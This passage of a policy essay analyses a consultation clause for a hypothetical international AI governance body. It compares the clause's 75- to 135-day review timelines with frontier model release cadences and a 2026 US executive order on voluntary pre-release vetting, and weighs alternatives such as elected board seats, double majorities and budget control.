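OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*) and released its successor 75 days later, on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra*). If the board had published its draft on 3 September, its reply would have been due on 17 November. Anthropic would also have released a new model in the meantime, since its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, day 67. A full suspension would have lasted until 16 January 2027.

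These intervals are not unusual. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model ability and tracks which model ranks highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until another model overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| Longest US government access under the June 2026 order | 30 |
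| Time for the assembly's advice | 45 |
| Median lead of a top model since GPT-4 | About 49 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (5 March to 23 April 2026) | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 |
| Time to the board's reply | 75 |
| Longest lead since GPT-4 (OpenAI's o1) | 98 |
| Time to the end of a full suspension | 135 |

Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, so important changes come less often than every seven weeks. Still, no model since GPT-4 has held the top score for as long as the clause's process could take.

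A testing requirement that arrives on day 135 misses one or two releases but applies to every later model, so the delay matters less than it might seem. The evidence goes out of date faster, because test results from day 0 may describe a model that few people still use on day 75. The board should therefore define the models covered by what they can do. Before it replies, it should also publish any new results that would change the argument.

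The clause would not work for decisions about whether a developer may release a particular model. The first row of the table comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The invented board's testers would also have 30 days, so an assembly that needs 45 days to advise would do so after the release.

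The assembly can therefore influence decisions on single models only through the general rule. The board could avoid consultation by writing a vague rule and settling everything important case by case. To prevent that, the rule should have to state which tests are compulsory and which results would stop a release. The assembly could then check in the board's annual report whether the board had applied the rule.

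Secrecy in the leading state could also disrupt the timetable. The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. One question this leaves open, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an international board's testers might be unable to examine an American model before release, whatever the board and the assembly had agreed.

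### Capability holders may stay out

If a state that leads in AI joins such a body, other states could slow its decisions and press for stricter rules. The leading state may therefore stay out, or join and leave after the first serious dispute.

The history of the American order shows how strongly some people in the leading state object to delay, even when no foreign government is involved. The version that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026 would have let companies submit their models for vetting up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it at the last minute, although Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system, and that a later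 administration might make it compulsory. Trump postponed the signing, saying that the United States was leading China and that the order "could've been a blocker" (Gold and Holmes, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

The United States government hesitated over a voluntary 90 days for its own agencies, so it is unlikely to welcome a compulsory 135 days at the request of foreign ones. Its absence would seriously weaken the rule. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Without the United States, the board's members could apply the rule to the most capable models only by making it a condition of access to their own markets.

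Supporters of the clause can reply that it delays rules and leaves developers free to release models in the meantime. If a testing requirement takes effect 60 days late, developers can go 60 more days without doing the tests. A capability holder that fears regulation loses nothing from such a delay unless the assembly's advice makes the rule stricter or the delayed rule would have relaxed an older one. This reply seems largely right about the suspension, but capability holders can still fear that the body will produce stricter rules in the first place.

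Capability holders may also be willing to negotiate over the length of a delay. Some AI companies had wanted a review period of around 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump signed the order less than two weeks after the postponement, with vetting of up to a month. The shorter period may have been why the order went ahead, but the final order also rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing, which may have mattered just as much.

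The value of membership limits how often the assembly can use full suspensions. Suppose membership is worth 25 a year to a capability holder, because one international rule replaces a dozen national ones, and each full suspension reduces that value by 10. The holder would accept two suspensions in a year but leave if it expected a third. The founders could therefore allow the assembly at most two a year. The board might then delay its most disputed rule until the assembly had used both, so the assembly would have to keep one in reserve.

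Sacks's worry that mild rules will grow into strict ones would apply to this body too. The founding treaty could require 12 board members to consent before any of the periods is lengthened. It could also require a year's notice of withdrawal, so that a state could not threaten to leave suddenly in every dispute. But a long notice period might discourage states from joining.

### Consulted states may remain spectators

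The states being consulted have the opposite objection, that the clause gives them too little influence. Nine board members can reject the advice every time, wait out the suspension and adopt the board's own text on day 135. The assembly also has a say only on drafts that the board chooses to write. If the assembly is worried about AI-run fraud and the board is not, the clause gives the assembly no way to put fraud on the agenda.

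A right of proposal would let the assembly add subjects to the board's agenda by sending it drafts. The board would have to reply within 75 days and would need nine votes to reject a draft. A suspension would have no effect here, because there would be no board measure to delay. The assembly would get a public answer and a recorded vote, which may be enough if the board just hadn't thought of the subject.

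The complaint about a determined majority is harder to answer. Supporters of consultation can point out that executives are seldom completely united, and that a consulted body needs only to make waiting less attractive to them than a partial concession. In the invented case, the assembly could win four languages from a board that had voted ten to five against all of them. But the assembly has no budget or other law to bargain with, whereas the European Parliament often had one when it used delay.

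The objection is therefore correct when the board is united and in no hurry. If states expect to face such a board often, they will want votes or control of money.

### What votes or budget control would cost

| Arrangement | What the assembly gains | Likely cost in membership | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation clause | A reasoned reply and a delay of up to 60 days | Some capability holders may hesitate | 75 to 135 days |
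| Five elected seats on the board | A deciding vote when capability holders disagree | Higher, and the largest states may demand a veto | Little, unless they get the veto |
| Double majority | A full veto over every measure | Highest among states that want binding rules | No upper limit |
| Control of the budget | Bargaining power once a year | High among the states that pay most | None for single measures, unless a dispute stops the work |

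*Voting seats.* Suppose the assembly elects five more members to the board, bringing it to 20, with 11 votes needed for a majority. If the five vote together, they can pass a measure that only six capability holders support and block one that ten support. The original board would have rejected the first measure and passed the second. Adding five members would slow the board's meetings only slightly, but five more governments would see its secret evidence.

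The main danger is that the most powerful states would ask for a veto in return, as they did when they founded the UN. A veto would let any one of them block a measure permanently, which would delay action much more than any suspension. Elected seats would also leave 173 states without a vote, so the body would still need a consultation clause for them.

*Double majorities.* Under this rule, a measure would need eight votes on the board and a majority in the assembly (97 votes if every state took part). A measure that both bodies support could pass fairly quickly, because the assembly could vote by day 75. If they disagree, the measure fails, however long they negotiate.

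A veto is also less useful to the assembly than it looks. An assembly that wants tests in 16 languages can threaten to block a rule that covers six, but blocking it would leave no tests in any language. A double majority most helps states that want fewer rules, since they can block a rule by winning in only one of the two bodies. Capability holders that want binding rules for their rivals would have little reason to join. The assembly would gain more from a veto over measures that relax existing safeguards, because using it would keep those safeguards in force.

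The assembly could vote on the board's budget each year and refuse an increase if the board kept ignoring advice. This would not slow any single rule, and it would give even a board willing to wait out delays a reason to listen. But the assembly's members need the testers that the budget pays for, so a large cut would hurt the members too.

The assembly's power over the budget also depends on who funds the body. If capability holders provide 80% of the money and the assembly blocks the budget, they can pay for tests through their own national institutes, leaving the assembly in control of only the remaining 20%. Founders could reduce this risk by guaranteeing funding for testing and letting the assembly vote only on increases above that level. This would keep testing going during a dispute and be easier for the main funders to accept, but it would give the assembly less bargaining power.

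If the founders can add only one of these to the consultation clause, a few elected seats seem the best choice, provided no state gets a veto in exchange. They add little delay and help the assembly in disputes where a suspension would not work because the board is in no hurry. Capability holders could still adopt any measure that 11 of the 15 support.
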